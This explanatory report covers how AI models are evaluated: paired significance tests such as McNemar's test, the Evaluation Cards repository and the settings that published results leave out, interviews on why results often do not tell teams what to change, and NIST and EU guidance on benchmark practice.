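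Its main test for paired results uses random sign flips. If two models are equally good, each difference between them could just as easily have gone the other way. The program repeatedly reverses the sign of some differences at random, recalculates the average gap and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. With twelve items or fewer, it tries every combination of signs instead. Suppose the models differ on five items and A wins all five. Only two of the 32 combinations are this one-sided (all wins for A or all for B), so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six wins out of six, it would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

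For right-or-wrong answers, evalci also offers McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model got right:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. In the earlier HumanEval example, b was 25 and c was 16, so χ² is 64/41, or 1.56. The p-value is 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Chandrahas checked the library against an established statistics package and in simulations, and says that no standard tool had offered these methods for item-level results. That claim is slightly too strong, since Inspect can already calculate clustered errors, but paired comparisons were a gap. The default formula for choosing the number of items is quick but assumes two separate groups of items, so anyone planning a paired comparison should use the slower simulation option and supply an estimate of how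 closely the models' results are related.

The library also cannot fix a bad comparison. Chandrahas could not tell whether all the MMLU scores in the library's demonstration came from the same harness. If they did not, differences in scoring code could cause part of each gap in scores, and a significance test would not reveal this.

### Trying to keep one common record

Every harness saves its results in its own format, and developers publish their results in blog posts, model documentation and papers. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository for these results. According to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), it accepts both overall scores and individual answers, and has converters for Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Each record can include who ran the test (the developer, an outsider or both together) and settings such as the temperature, length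 limit and prompt template.

Sources that share a format may still use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Evaluation Cards, a public website, matches these names and combines the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It also breaks each score down into five levels. A reader who starts from a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH can trace it to Artificial Analysis's results on MATH-500, then to a group of advanced problems, and finally to accuracy as the scoring rule. This shows that the figure covers only part of the original benchmark.

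The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Reuel and colleagues used it to measure what published results leave out:

- For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, the developers' records included none of these settings. The outside groups' records included 16.6 percent of them.
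- The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation that the site looks for.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

Some of these figures overstate the problem. Some models, including the strongest current ones, don't accept a temperature setting, so an empty temperature field is not an omission for them. A result also counts as incomplete even if only one setting is missing. Software and a language model extract much of the information on benchmarks, and they may miss something that a paper does state. The last figure covers only the small minority of results that several parties reported, and different prompts or settings could explain many of the disagreements. But readers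 who can't see the settings can't check that explanation, and nearly all results have no second score to compare.

Agent benchmarks are documented even less fully. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none fully identified the software environment, although an agent's score can depend on it. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but a second reader would probably agree that the agent papers give no cost figures.

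### Why results often did not tell teams what to change

Better records help only if someone can act on them. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. Most built products on models they accessed through another company's interface, at organizations ranging from startups to some of the largest US companies. Van der Maden and colleagues sorted what the practitioners did into ten practices.

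| Practice | Number of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Turning broad aims into specific criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics for practical reasons | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing within the organization on what is acceptable | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Building reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |
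| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

Some interviewees consulted public leaderboards to choose a model, but none reported running a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Only three used judge models, and another rejected them because a judge's verdict could not be traced.

The paper's main finding, which it calls the results-actionability gap, is that teams collected results but often could not turn them into improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or retrieval (the step that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt). Their measurements made the cause harder to find. An interviewee who worked on legal research explained that a thumbs-down from a user does not show which of many possible mistakes the product made. Another team reported only F1, an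 accuracy measure, because colleagues wanted a single number, even one they did not know how to calculate.

A team can often find the cause of errors by replacing one part of the system at a time. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers staff questions from a handbook and gets 70 of 100 right. The team reruns the test with the correct handbook pages supplied by hand, and the chatbot gets 90 right. Poor retrieval therefore accounts for about 20 of the 30 errors. The team can then keep the correct pages and try a new prompt or a different model on the 10 questions the chatbot still gets wrong. To do this, the team needs a record of which pages the chatbot retrieved for each question, which a total score does not contain.

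Planning tests around the changes a team could make also helps. One interviewee lists the things a product must not do, turns each into a requirement and links every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows what needs fixing. Another measures only what the team can improve. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, for evaluators with little time or money, France's evaluation institute recommends deciding first which results would change the next step. Steunebrink similarly argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* (December 2026) that benchmarks for agents should produce diagnostic results as well as an average.

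Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common the gap is, and the tools have improved since early 2025. The researchers also recruited participants through their own networks, social media and conferences, which may have attracted more people with strong views on evaluation. A larger survey is consistent with the interviews, though all 332 respondents worked at Microsoft. Van der Maden and colleagues report that only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5 percent chose their metrics ad hoc.

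The interviews also suggest that developers can misjudge what counts as a failure. In one user test, a voice assistant did something only loosely related to what the person had asked. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the assistant had done exactly the right thing. A scorer based on the engineers' specification would have marked the response as wrong.

### What official guidance asks for

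Three official documents set out what a good evaluation should include. NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests, is the most detailed on analysis. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments due by March 31. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

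Princeton University's comment on the draft describes the last stage, in which evaluators should account for prediction noise and data noise, and recognize that the prompt format may add error the analysis leaves out. The draft also says they should consider publishing item-level results and should limit their claims to what the test supports. It describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

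The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated attempts at each item a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of attempts as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. They also warn that wrong answer keys distort measures of an agent's confidence more than measures of its accuracy. If an agent is right and confident but the key is wrong, the evaluator records both a failure and overconfidence.

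The Network's guide of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends a defined construct, repeated trials, error estimates and a check of any judge model, and it also explains how to keep records. According to the guide, evaluators should save the judge's outputs along with the tested model's, and label each log as a trial run, a tuning run or the final test. They should also number versions of a test so that readers can see how much has changed. If the hospital corrects a programming error in version 1.0.0, the next version is 1.0.1, whereas a redesigned test becomes version 2.0.0 so that readers know not to compare the scores directly.

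The guide does not cover how to interpret results, design new tests or handle problems specific to agents. An evaluator who follows all of it could still draw the wrong conclusion from a carefully recorded score. According to the AISI announcement, the Network will focus particularly on agents in its future work.

NIST has started to cover some of the missing subjects in two more first drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the August draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on the other draft in November. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it.

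NIST and the Network did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In February 2026 the Network published a preliminary list of agreed practices after a meeting that NIST's AI centre hosted in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the list reflects much of the centre's own work, including its draft on benchmarks.

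The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives less detail on method but is more closely tied to law. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it has the cause the evaluator thinks it has, rather than, for example, a broken scorer. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

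### Which demands can software enforce?

A program can refuse to publish a score until certain information is present. It can't judge whether the information is any good.

| Demand | Where it appears | What software can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear objective or construct | NIST draft, Network's guide | Reject a test with no description | Whether the description is precise and fits the purpose |
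| Reproducibility | All three | Save versions, settings and outputs | How much of the record to publish |
| Estimates of uncertainty | NIST draft, Network's guide | Calculate the intervals | Which items are related, and which accuracy matters |
| Validation of judge models | Network's guide | Compare verdicts with human labels | Who should label, and how much error is acceptable |
| Internal validity | EU code | Run known right and wrong answers through the scorer | Whether something else could explain the score |
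| External validity | All three | Vary the prompts and conditions | Whether the test resembles real use |

Even reproducibility, which software supports best, requires someone to decide what to keep secret. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold test items on chemical or biological weapons and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help someone cause harm and would let the answers into training data.

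Making more fields compulsory would close some of the gaps that Evaluation Cards found, but Reuel and colleagues chose to accept partly completed records. Earlier reporting forms took a lot of manual work, and few people filled them in. A voluntary tool with strict requirements might lose its users. A regulator, a journal or a large customer is in a stronger position to require complete records, because a developer who wants approval, publication or a contract has a reason to do the work.

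Compulsory fields work well for facts that the harness already stores, such as the model version or the number of attempts, but badly for the construct (what the evaluation is meant to measure). A hospital could type "summary quality" as its construct, and the software would accept it. Someone who knows how family doctors use the summaries has to read that entry and ask whether a wrong dose should count for more than a missing appointment.
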